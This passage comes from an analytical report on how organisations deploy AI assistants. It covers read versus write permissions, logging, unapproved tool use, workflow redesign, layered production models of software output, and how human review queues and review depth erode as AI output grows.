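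But a sign-off is not a human checkpoint, because the data protection officer who lets the assistant read medical receipts never sees a claim, so she cannot notice when the assistant misreads one. She is also easy to bypass if the pilot already has a folder of exported data and gradually starts handling real cases. The National Audit Office lists pilots "drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls of trying out AI.

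### Permission to write

Read permission lets an AI claims assistant look up whether a policy covers spoiled food. With write permission, it can also change the claim's status, enter a payout or release the money. The owner of the claims database, the security team and whoever in finance answers for payments all have to approve write access. They risk more than they do with read access, because the assistant's mistakes can change the record everyone else relies on, not just produce a bad draft.

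The closest official evidence on this step is the National Audit Office's comparison of two kinds of fraud control. A detective control looks for suspicious payments after the money has gone, using only an extract from existing systems. A preventive control flags a payment before it is made, so it has to work inside the live process, with real-time data and sometimes a modified or new system. Most of the tools the auditors saw in government were detective, as were the vast majority of the 28 data-sharing arrangements. Preventive controls don't necessarily write data to a system, so the parallel is loose, but the comparison suggests that organizations often settle for the shallower connection.

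If the claims assistant has read-only access, a handler has to process each draft by opening the claim, typing in the sum and submitting it. This work also serves as an incidental check, because the handler may notice that the customer claimed for the same freezer in January.

With the fraud tools, by contrast, deeper integration strengthens human oversight. With a shallow connection, staff investigate payments after they have gone out, while a deeper one shows them a suspicious payment in time to stop it. So a lack of integration protects human judgment only where it happens to leave a person between the output and its effect.

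Organizations can also deliberately limit write permission. Lorica describes DBS, a Singaporean bank where chains of 70 to 80 agents help prepare credit memos and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Organizations can instead make the assistant ask before every change, but this stops working if users switch the prompts off.

### Logging what the system did

An organization that wants to reconstruct a decision needs the records as the system read them, because a policy database shows the current address, not last March's. It also needs the model version, its instructions, the output, any change a person made and the action that followed. The data protection officer has to agree to keeping this log, since it is another copy of people's personal data, and someone has to pay to store it.

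Collecting all this is much easier when the assistant works inside the claims system, because one record can then link the draft to the payment. The insurer can also see how long each handler had a claim open before approving it. An approval after four seconds is fairly good evidence that the handler didn't read the claim, though a longer time doesn't prove that she did.

Some companies now build logging once for all their agents. Lorica reports that the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie set up a shared platform for developing and running agents after finding that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment. The ride-hailing company Lyft combines records of what its agents did in production with offline tests.

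In government, even basic documentation is patchy. British public bodies have to publish descriptions of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public, but the National Audit Office found that they had not done so for most of their data analytics tools for fighting fraud. Officials said openness could help fraudsters evade controls. The descriptions cover whole tools, so they don't show how well anyone logs individual cases.

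### Two claims assistants compared

Suppose the insurer can choose between a read-only assistant and one that pays claims under $500 by itself and refers refusals and doubtful claims to a handler.

| | Read-only assistant | Read-write assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees a payout before it takes effect | The handler who types it in | Nobody, unless the assistant refers the claim |
| Who sees a refusal before it takes effect | The handler who sends it | The handler who receives the referral |
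| What the claims file shows later | The sum and the handler's name | The sum, the draft, the records behind it and any human change |
| How the insurer finds similar errors | Staff reopen files one by one | Staff search the log |

If the read-only assistant drafts a payment of 320 dollars and the handler pays 230, nobody can tell later from the claims file whether she corrected the amount or mistyped it. The assistant may keep a log of its drafts, but someone would have to match the log to the payments by hand.

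Suppose a storm brings in 1,000 claims, and a fault in the weather lookup makes the assistant accept 40 from streets that never lost power. With the read-only assistant, handlers type in all 1,000 payouts. If they notice one bad claim in ten (an invented rate, since nobody has measured it here), they stop four and pay 36. The read-write assistant might refer none of the 40 to handlers, because a wrong weather report looks as certain as a right one, and it would then pay them all.

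Once somebody knows about the fault, though, the read-write assistant is far better. A search of its log finds every claim that relied on the bad report, while staff with the read-only assistant have to go through a thousand files. But the insurer first has to discover the fault. One of the more likely ways is for a handler to wonder why a customer on her own street is claiming for a power cut, and with the read-write assistant she no longer handles that claim.

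The insurer could avoid some of this trade-off by letting the assistant enter a draft into the claims system but allowing only a handler to release the money. The log would then be complete, and a person would still approve every payment. But the handler would no longer have to type anything, so whether she noticed the wrong street would depend on how carefully she read the screen.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

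All of this assumes that the handler uses the insurer's assistant. If she has to wait a year for it, she may paste the claim into a chatbot on her phone. Employers have good reasons to restrict AI tools, and all 12 agencies in the GAO audit did so. Two of them limited commercial tools to public information, but such a rule excludes the files about real people that take up most of a handler's day.

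When an insurer's employee uses her own chatbot account to write a refusal letter, the claims file contains the letter under her name, with nothing to show that a chatbot wrote it. Any record of the conversation is in an account that the insurer can't search. If the chatbot misread an exclusion in the policy, the insurer has no way to find other letters with the same mistake. Officially, the insurer's AI deployment is still a pilot that affects no customers.

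Estimates of how many employees use AI outside their IT department's control vary widely. The soundest recent one comes from the computer maker Lenovo, which surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in December 2025 and January 2026. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that they worked for organizations with at least 1,000 staff in 12 countries. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third of them used AI outside IT's control. Lenovo sells equipment and services to IT departments, so it has an interest in a high figure, but its estimate is well below the others.

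In a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 American employees, 59% used tools their company had not formally approved, as did 93% of the executives and senior managers surveyed (Journal of Accountancy, *Lurking in the shadows*). In an online poll of 1,020 employees in May 2026, 76% used personally sourced AI tools for work, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

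Part of the spread comes from the definitions. A worker whose employer has no AI policy can use a tool she found herself without breaking any rule, and 52% of people in the May poll said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free ones. The Census researchers also found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it. These percentages therefore combine people who bypassed a restriction with people who faced none. They also count workers rather than decisions, so someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as someone who used it to refuse a claim.

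The insurer has no record of the draft, whether the handler broke a rule or had no rule to follow. A stricter ban might reduce the number of unrecorded drafts, but it would also give handlers who kept producing them a reason to hide what they were doing. An approved assistant that could read the claim, even without write access, would at least leave the insurer with a copy of the draft.

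## Workflow redesign and the limits of faster tasks

An insurer can give its AI claims assistant every record and permission it needs, get each draft within minutes, and still settle hardly any more claims. Suppose a handler spends an hour on each claim: 20 minutes drafting the decision, 25 checking the evidence and 15 talking to the customer. If AI cuts the drafting to two minutes, a claim takes 42 minutes and she can settle about 43% more of them. Even if drafting took no time, she could settle at most 50% more, because checking the evidence and talking to the customer would still take 40 minutes.

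Even this assumes that she can use the time she saves. If her decisions go to a finance clerk who already releases 50 payments a day and can't release more, the insurer still pays 50 claims a day and the rest wait. Economists call a step like the clerk's a weak link. Weak links matter when the steps are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others.

*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a newsletter post by aleximas, points out that tasks without AI help may also take longer if nobody adapts the workflow to what the AI produces. A three-page AI draft, for instance, takes longer to check than the half page a handler would have written herself.

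### A model of production in layers

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) turn this idea into a model of software development, where almost every step leaves a record. Developers write lines of code in files and save related changes as a commit. They submit commits to a project as a pull request, a proposed change that other developers normally review before merging it. From time to time they package the project as a release, a numbered version that people can install. The model treats lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases as six layers, each combining the output of the one below with some new work.

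People or AI can do the new work. The model calls the total the effective input, *e*:

e = Bp + min(a, φh)

Here *p* is the time a developer spends producing output herself, and *B* is the factor by which AI multiplies what she produces in that time. Without AI, *B* is 1. For the output AI generates for her, *a* is the amount, *h* is the time she spends reviewing it, and φ (phi) is how much she can review per unit of time. The term min(a, φh) is the smaller of the two quantities, so AI output counts only once someone has reviewed it.

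If the claims handler's assistant drafts 200 claims a day and she reviews ten an hour for six hours, then *a* is 200, φh is 60, and 60 claims go out. A better assistant that drafted 400 a day would leave the total at 60, but one more hour of review would raise it to 70.

Each layer then combines *e* with the output from the layer below, *x*, to make its own output, *y*:

y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

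The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. The important quantity is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is close to zero, the layer needs both inputs in nearly fixed proportions, as a pair of shoes needs a left and a right. When σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for a shortage of review. The exponent ρ (rho) expresses σ in a form convenient for the formula.

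Now suppose AI multiplies the output from below by a factor *A*, while *e* stays the same. Dividing the new *y* by the old one gives the factor by which the layer's output grows:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

θ (theta) stands for αx^ρ / [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]. It measures how much the layer depends on the output from below. If *x* rises by 1%, *y* rises by about θ%.

We assume σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, and θ = 0.5. If the amount of code doubles, A^ρ is 2^−3, or one eighth. The bracket is then 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so the next layer's output rises by about 21%. If the amount of code grows without limit, A^ρ approaches zero, the bracket approaches 0.5 and the result approaches 1.26, so the next layer's output rises by only about 26%.

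The gain shrinks again at each later layer. With the same values, the original doubling raises output by 21% one layer later, 9% two layers later and 4% three layers later. A tool that helps a little near the end of the process can therefore raise final output more than one that helps a lot at the start.

The ceiling rises steeply with σ and disappears once σ reaches 1. With θ still at 0.5, unlimited code doubles the next layer's output if σ is 0.5 and multiplies it by eight if σ is 0.75.

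The formula also holds people's effort at the later layers fixed. Real developers would spend some of the time they save on writing on reviewing instead, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, but the model has no simple solution if they can. The formula therefore probably overstates the bottleneck when one person both drafts and checks the work. It fits better when another team with its own budget handles the next step.

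### How far the gains travel in software

To measure real gains, Demirer and colleagues combined public activity on GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI coding tools. Their sample covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

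The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers in the adopter's own year would have been using AI without leaving a public trace. They compared how each pair's activity changed between the 11 weeks before adoption and weeks 21 to 30 after it. Starting at week 21 leaves out the burst of experimenting that follows any new tool.

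| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All tools, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

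The last column adds up the other three, so its figure for releases excludes any contribution from autonomous agents. These agents cannot publish releases themselves, and the researchers could not isolate their indirect effect. This omission explains part of the fall from 180% to 30%. Interactive agents alone give a fairer comparison, and their effect still falls steeply, from 109% more commits to 20% more releases.

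The values of θ and σ come from the autocomplete column only, because autocomplete helps with writing code but not with any later step. The best fit is θ of about 0.75 and σ of about 0.25. With those values, the formula predicts that a 228% rise in lines leads to gains of roughly 55%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the five later layers, close to the measured figures. But two adjustable numbers can fit five points fairly easily, and Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and the values suggestive.

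The figures for agents don't fit the same curve. With θ at 0.75, even unlimited code should raise the number of files by no more than 59%, but interactive agents raised it by 187%. This is probably because agents also help with later steps, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer. If so, the bottleneck is moving further along the process as the tools improve.

The data support the conclusion that human work in general holds releases back, but they don't isolate the effect of review. Between a pull request and a release, someone also has to decide what the product needs, test it, integrate it with other people's work and judge whether it is ready. Review is certainly part of this work, and probably a large part, but σ = 0.25 describes all the human work at a layer, and the study counts pull requests and releases without timing the steps between them.

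A release can also contain more than it used to. If a team that publishes every month now puts twice as many improvements into each version, its release count doesn't reflect the gain. The study has almost no direct measure of quality. Its closest measure is app store data. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are poor or people have limited attention for new ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reaches a similar position from public software packages. Developers have been publishing them faster since coding agents arrived, but that doesn't establish how much more usable software there is.

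### How much weight the software figures can bear

Developers chose when to adopt a tool, and they may have done so just as a busy period began. To see how much this could matter, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise, which is much smaller than 109%, and Docker may have caused some of it. Their autocomplete estimate is also not far from the 26% found in an earlier field experiment.

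The average gain overstates the rise in total code because each developer's percentage change counts equally, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Adding the three generations together also combines people who took up autocomplete in 2022 with different people who took up agents in 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), which followed open-source projects instead of individuals, found large early gains in speed only where an agent was the project's first visible AI tool. Projects that already used AI in their code editors gained little or only briefly.

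The release figures are the least reliable. Most developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers had to leave them out. The 20% average also combines a 29% rise among users of Anthropic's Claude Code with a rise of about 1% or less among users of the other two agents, though the margins of error for those two are too wide to rule out a moderate gain.

Randomized experiments would avoid most of these problems, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned and 4% less among 47 new ones, though neither result clearly differed from zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers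 said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but considers its data very weak evidence of how large.

All of these figures describe public code and tools that developers adopted by the end of 2025. They leave out the internal systems of banks and insurers, where a change may need approval from people who have never used GitHub. Commits have probably risen further since then, because the gain in commits among the earliest Claude Code users jumped when a stronger model arrived in November 2025. It is unclear whether releases have kept pace.

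### Faster review and weaker review look alike

The most important variable in the model for human oversight is φ, the amount of AI output a person can review in a given time. When AI drafts more than people can check, extra drafts add nothing and extra reviewers cost money, but doubling φ doubles the number of decisions that go out. A manager who needs results from the system therefore has a strong incentive to raise φ.

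Suppose the handler reviews 60 drafts a day. Three are wrong and she catches two of them. Her insurer then gives her a screen that puts the policy clause, the receipt and the weather record beside each draft, so that she can review 120 a day just as carefully. Now six drafts are wrong, she catches four, and two get through. A rival insurer sets a target of 120 without buying a new screen. Its handler stops opening the receipts and catches two of the six, so four wrong decisions reach customers. These error rates are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. Both insurers have doubled φ, settle 120 claims a day and can show a human decision on every one, even though the rival lets through twice as many errors.

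Demirer and colleagues treat φ mainly as a measure of how good the AI is, since better code takes less effort to check. If an insurer's assistant makes half as many mistakes, the insurer can sensibly spend less time checking each draft. In the model's limiting case, φ is infinite and AI output needs no review. An organization that simply stopped reviewing would have the same output figures as one whose AI became that reliable.

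The model cannot separate these cases because it leaves out errors and counts all reviewed output as good. The GitHub data have the same gap, since a release counts once whether colleagues read every line of it or none. The model also assumes that unreviewed AI output is worthless, which makes review a technical necessity, like compiling the code. In a company, review is usually only a rule, since unreviewed drafts can still be sent to customers, and a backlog of drafts awaiting review gives the company a reason to relax it.

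How much code is rewritten after it is merged gives some indication of its quality. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed code from five agents after developers had merged it into fairly popular open-source projects. The study did not find the large increase in rewriting that early commentators had predicted, at least within 90 days, which is mildly reassuring about the quality of the merged code. The agents may have written cautious code, or the developers may have given them only small, well-defined tasks, and the study could not distinguish these explanations.

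It did find large differences between agents in how often developers later reversed their changes and how often the code handled passwords and keys carelessly, so a company that sets one review target for all "AI code" will give some agents' work too little review time. But reversals reflect only the mistakes somebody noticed. An organization has to plant errors or recheck a sample of approved decisions from scratch to find out whether a rise in φ came from better review or from less of it.

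### Delayed gains from electricity and computers

If later steps limit the gains from a faster task, the obvious remedy is to change them too. With earlier technologies, this took a long time. In the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification, factory owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The larger gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the flow of work.

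Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists took about 13 years after that remark to reach a consensus, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

Some evidence points to such a delay for AI itself. McElheran et al. (2025) studied American manufacturers between 2017 and 2021, before generative AI, using data collected with the Census Bureau. On average, deploying AI made firms' results considerably worse at first, and growth followed later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after its shape on a chart. The early losses varied widely with a firm's age, strategy and management practices.

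The J-curve calls for caution because it comforts anyone whose AI project is losing money. A company at the bottom of the curve has the same accounts as one that has bought something useless, so it needs other evidence that a recovery is coming, such as a process that now takes fewer steps. The history is also little help in predicting what happens to checks when work is reorganized. A factory that moved its machines could see at once if parts stopped arriving at the next bench, but an insurer that removes a handoff between two departments may not learn for months that someone in the second department used to spot forged receipts.

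### How many firms redesign the work

Most firms seem to be at the stage of the single large motor, or not far past it. In Deloitte's *Enterprise AI trends in 2026*, 48% of the nearly 3,700 professionals polled said their organization had introduced AI without redesigning the workflows or roles around it, and only 12% reported redesign at scale. Deloitte sells advice on redesign and its respondents may not be typical, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

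Insurance Business' *Canadian insurers lead on AI uptake as overall business adoption lags* reports that 40% of Canadian businesses that had adopted AI in the past year had redesigned workflows, about as many as had trained staff to use it (39%). This is compatible with Deloitte's numbers, because a business could report redesigned workflows after changing one form. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 44% of businesses using AI had changed their training or staffing practices, and most of those had trained existing employees.

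Leaders expect much more redesign. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) cites another Deloitte survey, in which 74% of leaders expected companies to redesign nearly half of their business processes around AI agents within four years, but only 16% felt prepared.

Establishing whether redesign pays off is harder than measuring how common it is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found in the Census data that firms did better commercially if they used AI in more functions and tasks and invested more in their operations to support it. This correlation is consistent with redesign improving results, but it could also arise because well-run firms both perform better and can afford to use AI widely.

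The same analysis also found that firms that spread AI across more functions, and invested more in operations, were more likely to have reduced employment. Once the researchers accounted for both, wider use of AI in individual workers' tasks had no significant link to job cuts. So a firm that gives its claims handlers a chatbot will probably keep them, while one that rebuilds the claims process is more likely to end up with fewer people who could notice an error. Few firms in the survey had cut any jobs, so for now this applies to a small minority.

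Redesign can also remove a human checkpoint even when the people stay. In 12% of Deloitte's responses, AI runs a process from end to end and people audit the outcomes instead of approving each step. Deloitte describes this as the most mature arrangement. If the outcome is a payment or a refusal letter, the audit comes too late to stop a mistake before it takes effect. Most respondents are more cautious, and 69% allow AI no autonomy or limit it to low-risk, reversible actions.

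### What companies removed and what they kept

Successful redesigns often remove the steps between people but keep the person who decides. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, a customer service adviser used to click through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, which took ten minutes. Now she types a prompt. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports a 64% cut in the time it takes to handle a case. The adviser still talks to the customer and decides whether to offer the code, so the designed check survives, but incidental checks may be lost. While clicking through the screens, she could have noticed that the customer had received a code last week. Now she will notice only if the software shows it. For a discount code, that chance clearly didn't justify ten minutes of clicking.

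Allianz's Australian system for spoiled-food claims removed more of the human work. A person still decides whether to pay, but she relies on an AI agent's summary, which gives her less information than handlers had when they gathered the evidence themselves.

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose which processes to give to AI agents by looking for work that was frequent, laborious and dependent on data. Lazzaro reports that the agents processed about $500 million of sales invoices for one product line in six months. The price on each invoice depends on the by-products in that load of material, so the calculation is complicated, and an error could be expensive. The company set targets for each process, and its chief information officer, Bert Odinet, reports significant savings. The agents clearly removed a lot of manual processing, but the savings don't show whether anyone still checks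 prices before invoices go out. Customers provide a partial check, since they will usually complain if they are overcharged, but they may not if they are undercharged.

These are companies' own accounts of projects they are proud of, and some of the same companies had false starts. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, cut the number for its own operations from hundreds to a few. "We chased too much all at once," Andy White, the executive in charge, told Lazzaro.

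The payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a company reversing an AI deployment, although it reversed less than the headlines suggested. In early 2024 it made an AI assistant the first point of contact for customer service. According to Gizmodo, Klarna claimed that the assistant handled two thirds of conversations within a month and did the work of 700 agents. The company stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

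Klarna had removed the human who answers first but kept a route to human agents, a few thousand of whom worked for outside contractors. The technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested the assistant in 2024, told his followers that it recited the documentation and passed him on quickly, "basically as a filter to get to customer support". In 2025 Klarna added human agents in a trial where people would choose their own hours and work from home, starting with two freelance agents (Fortune, 2025). The company insisted that the trial was "not a step back from automation", in a statement quoted in Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. Its later claims support this. By early 2026 it said the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's investor research page *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

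So Klarna kept the assistant in production and changed the human support behind it. A person reviews the assistant's answer only when a customer asks. That works for customers who know the answer is wrong and are patient enough to object. A customer who is wrongly told that she has missed a refund deadline, and believes it, won't reach the person who could have corrected the mistake.

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles, saying that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. It later reversed the job cuts entirely. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reports that the bank said the bot was meant to take simple queries. But according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, the bank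 was offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age, a technology magazine, that it had been wrong to declare the roles redundant. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had risen, apologized and let the staff choose between staying and voluntary redundancy. The union had an interest in its version of events, but the bank's concession supports the main point.

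In the terms of the layered model, the bank had expected the bot's output to replace human effort, but it still needed that effort alongside the bot. The bot removed a handoff for customers with easy questions. The bank kept the 45 roles only because it backed down, after adding overtime and having team leaders answer calls. Using team leaders this way weakens oversight without showing up in call statistics, because a team leader who is answering phones has less time to help a colleague with a difficult case or to notice that the bot keeps giving callers the same wrong answer. The staff could tell that the bank had misjudged the number of calls because they were answering them. Wrong answers would have been much harder for them to notice, since a caller who believes the bot has no reason to ring back.

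## The human review queue

A rule that a person must check every AI output works only if the reviewers have enough time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on patent offices and other institutions that have to examine whatever people submit, writes the condition as:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs to check one, and C is the total reviewer time available. In the layered model of software production, φ stood for how much a person can review per unit of time, so L is 1/φ.

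L is the time a review needs at the required depth, which may be longer than the time reviewers spend. If L were the time they spend, an organization could meet the condition just by telling them to hurry.

### Ten reviewers with three times the work

Suppose an insurer has ten claims handlers who each have six hours a day to review AI drafts, or 3,600 minutes in total. They receive 300 drafts a day and need ten minutes for each, so reviewing takes 3,000 minutes, or 83% of the time available.

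The insurer then extends the assistant to more kinds of claims, and the handlers receive 900 drafts a day. If they still spend ten minutes reviewing each draft properly, they finish 360 a day and the other 540 pile up. After one working week, 2,700 drafts are waiting. They could instead cut review to four minutes per draft and finish all 900. Or they could review 360 properly and send out the other 540 unread, which lowers coverage to 40%.

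Customers complain about a backlog, and managers can count it. Shorter reviews and unread drafts cause no delay, so an insurer that can't hire more handlers may well end up with one or the other without anyone deciding on it.

Suppose also that 5% of the drafts are wrong and that a ten-minute review catches 60% of errors (both figures are invented). With 300 drafts a day, 15 are wrong, and the handlers catch nine and miss six. With 900 drafts a day, 45 are wrong, and because the handlers review only 40% of the drafts, they catch about 11 errors and miss 34. Naito points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Detected errors rise slightly in this example, so a manager who counts corrections would think the check was working as well as before, even though nearly six times as many wrong decisions reach customers.

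How likely V is to outgrow C depends on the kind of work. The number of claims filed limits how many decisions the insurer's assistant can draft. Naito likewise excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital's caseload limits the volume and training or hiring may keep pace. In this kind of work, reviewers run short of time mostly because managers cut the number of reviewers or give the system more to do. Software development has no comparable limit, since a developer with several AI agents can propose far more changes than her colleagues can read.

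### Why delays grow before the limit

A team that is busy 83% of the time looks as if it could take on another 20% of work. In principle it can, but delays become serious well before that point. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to human review of AI output:

average wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here u is the share of time the team is busy, which equals VL/C, and m is the average time the team takes per draft. If ten handlers each need ten minutes per draft, the team finishes one draft a minute, so m is one minute. The term c² measures how much review times vary and equals their variance divided by the square of their mean. The table assumes c² is 1, which makes the middle term 1 as well.

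| Drafts per day | Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 300 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 324 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 342 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 351 | 97.5% | 39 minutes |
| 357 | 99% | 119 minutes |

Going from 300 to 357 drafts a day adds 19% to the work but makes the wait 24 times as long, because drafts arrive unevenly and the team needs spare time to recover from each cluster. At 300 drafts a day, the handlers have time for another 60, so they can absorb 30 extra drafts after a storm in half a day. At 357, they have time for only three more, so the same 30 drafts take ten working days to clear, and another cluster will usually arrive before then.

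The steep rise in waits near the limit matters more than the exact minutes. The formula treats the team as one very fast worker and assumes that drafts arrive at random. With ten separate handlers, waits would be somewhat shorter but would rise just as steeply.

AI can also lengthen the queue by making the work less predictable. Most drafts are quick to check, but a few contain an error that nobody notices until it comes back as a complaint. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of checking, and 15% of drafts also need repairs that average about two hours and twenty minutes. This cuts the average task from 60 minutes to 51. But if the team was busy only half the time before AI, their formula shows the average wait rising from 33 minutes to 42. If the team was busy more than about 76% of the time, AI shortens the wait because the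 time saved outweighs the effect of the extra variation.

When a team has more work than it can finish, AI relieves the backlog only if checking a draft and later fixing any errors takes less time, on average, than doing the task by hand. Suppose a claims handler can settle a simple claim by hand in 12 minutes. If checking a draft takes her 10 minutes, and one draft in ten later takes 30 minutes to fix, each claim takes 13 minutes on average. The backlog then grows faster than before, even though the assistant writes each draft in seconds.

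Bartolucci and Vivo also show why a sensible reviewer may check less as the queue grows. Each minute she spends on one draft delays every draft behind it. If she weighs that delay against the loss from a missed error, she reads only the drafts that look risky enough, and that threshold rises as the queue grows. In one of their examples, the drafts become riskier on average, which creates more work, and her threshold rises from an 11% perceived chance of error to 33%. She would have reviewed a draft that she thought had a 30% chance of being wrong before the change, but not after it.

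The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not fitted to any real team. The threshold also depends on what the reviewer counts as a loss. If the insurer's targets reward closed claims but don't count wrongful refusals, a handler has reason to leave even more drafts unread than the model's threshold implies. Reviewers can miss errors for other reasons, even when they have plenty of time.

### How much time more reviewers buy

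Hiring more reviewers may help only for a while. Naito assumes that the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by at most a fixed amount. Under those assumptions, the load eventually exceeds capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year and the staff otherwise stays the same, doubling the staff delays that point by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. The ten handlers with 300 drafts a day would run out of time after about eight months, and twenty handlers after about three years and four months.

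Naito concludes that slowing the growth of the load is a different and more powerful kind of remedy than adding capacity. That is right for an organization with a lot of spare reviewer time, but less so for one near its limit. Halving the growth rate to 15% would give the ten handlers about 16 months instead of eight, a much smaller gain than ten new colleagues would bring.

He calls the capacity condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and the 30% is an example, not a measurement. The result also depends on the load growing by the same percentage indefinitely. If capacity grows by a higher percentage than the load, perhaps because better drafts take less time to check, the load never catches up.

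### A software company told to double its output

The most detailed record of a review queue under pressure comes from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, along with logs of who used AI and when.

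The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after she started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose about 12% at first and kept rising with use, reaching about 46% above the earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. AI very probably raised output, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

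The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so most other companies should probably expect a smaller gain.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the pull requests were larger.

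| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| People only approved it, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Software reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

People were doing more reviewing than before, though these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Reviewers commented on roughly 65 of them, up from 39, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

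The ten handlers in the example had to choose between a backlog, quicker reviews and unread drafts, and this company had some of each. The queue grew in 2025, until the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from a developer's first edit to the merge. That threshold fell in early 2026, mainly because more pull requests skipped human review. For pull requests with reviewer comments, it peaked near 114 hours and stayed around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

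The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. If she had read the additional changes as closely as the earlier ones, she would probably have commented on at least a few of them. Some silent approvals may still follow a careful review, since a reviewer can find nothing to say or discuss the change with its author in person.

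Human review also declined for code that developers wrote themselves. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the rest. A check can therefore weaken for all of an organization's work, even if AI produces only some of it.

### What flat revert rates can show

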